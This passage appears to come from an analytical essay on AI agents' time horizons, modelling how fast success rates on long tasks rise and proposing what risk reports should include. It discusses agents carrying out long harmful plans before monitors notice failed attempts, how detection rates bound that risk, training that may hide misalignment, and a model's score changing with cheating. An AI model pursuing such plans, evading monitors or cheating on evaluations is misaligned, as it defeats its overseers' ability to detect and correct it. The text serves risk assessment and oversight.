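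That figure depends on the choice of curve as heavily as the 99% horizon does. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours, the 2.6% horizon is about 140 hours under a constant hazard. Under a logistic curve whose 80% horizon is one-fifth of its 50% horizon, it is about 1,800 hours, or most of a working year. In that case, many plans much longer than the 50% horizon would still be too likely to succeed. Measuring success rates at these lengths directly would require many tasks that take hundreds of hours, and METR's January suite had none over 30 hours.

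### How quickly the protection could fade

One of two common replies to arguments based on time horizons is that benchmarks overstate what agents can do in messy settings. In its 2025 assessment, METR noted that agents able to solve many hour-long coding tasks also made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. METR therefore treats benchmark results as a rough upper limit on real-world ability.

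The gap between agents' benchmark results and their workplace performance is a good reason to doubt that an agent could carry out a harmful plan today, but that may not last. Even if workplace horizons are 33 times shorter than forecasts based on benchmarks, as Naam calculates, the difference is about five doublings. Workplace horizons would make that up in 18 months if they doubled every 3.6 months, as METR's do, and later if they keep growing more slowly. The gap also means that agents will cause more accidents in ordinary work than their benchmark results suggest.

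The second reply is that reliability at any fixed task length rises quickly as horizons double. On the logistic curve, each doubling multiplies the odds of success by 2^β. The number of doublings needed to go from 50% to a success rate of r is therefore

n = log₂(r/(1 − r)) / β

The table applies this to 27-hour tasks, again with β at 0.86. Kinniment and colleagues found that these were the longest tasks public models completed half the time.

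| Success rate on 27-hour tasks | Doublings needed | At 3.6 months per doubling | At 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.3 | 8 months | 16 months |
| 90% | 3.7 | 13 months | 26 months |
| 95% | 4.9 | 18 months | 35 months |
| 99% | 7.7 | 28 months | 54 months |
| 99.9% | 11.6 | 42 months | 81 months |

If the trend and the curve both hold, the leading public models will complete 99% of today's 27-hour tasks around March 2029. With other curves, the wait ranges from 22 months (assuming a constant hazard) to 40 months (assuming the tenfold ratio first measured for Claude Opus 4.6).

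Occasional failures on trivial tasks could delay this further. If an agent fails 0.5% of the time however easy the task is, it needs 8.9 doublings, or 32 months. But the 3.6-month doubling time could shorten if AI speeds up AI research further.

A harmful plan could become a serious risk well before agents reach 99%. On the same assumptions, a plan with a 1% chance of success per attempt today would have about a 7% chance after one year and 35% after two. If people kept noticing half of the failures, the chance of success before detection would rise from 2% to 13% and then 52%. Better detection alone could not keep that chance at 2%, because after a year the agent would have a 7% chance of succeeding on its first attempt, even if people noticed every failure.

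These numbers rest on the assumption that harmful plans get easier for agents at the same rate as METR's software tasks, which nobody has shown. Even so, they imply that a safety argument based on an agent's unreliability holds only for a limited time and should state how long. METR's 2025 assessment covered only the following six months.

### What a risk report should give

A single time horizon can't support all three claims, because each depends on different successes or failures. The evidence suggests reporting at least the following figures:

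| Claim | Figures to report |
|---|---|
| An agent could carry out a long harmful plan | Success rates on the longest tasks, even when they are low. The chance of at least one success in several attempts. The share of failed attempts that monitors notice, and how long people take to respond. |
| Agents could speed up AI research | Success rates with and without human help, by type and length of task. The cost of a failed run and the time needed for review. Any measured change in the pace of progress. |
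| Agents could do harm by failing at ordinary work | The number of runs. The rate of harmful side effects, including in runs that completed the task. The share of harmful runs that people notice, and how long this takes. |

A company could estimate what share of failed attempts its monitors notice by having a team stage some in a test environment. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes analysing whether a developer's internal agents could do serious harm without anyone catching them, and whether training may hide signs of worse misalignment. The answers to both questions affect how far an outsider can trust a reported detection rate.

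A report that gives time horizons should include both the 50% and 80% figures with their confidence intervals. It should also give results with cheating counted as failure and as success, since that choice changed GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% horizon by a factor of more than 20. The upper end of the range matters most when a company argues that a model is too weak to be dangerous, and the lower end when it argues that people can rely on the model. A 99% horizon should appear only as a range across several curves, clearly labeled as an extrapolation.
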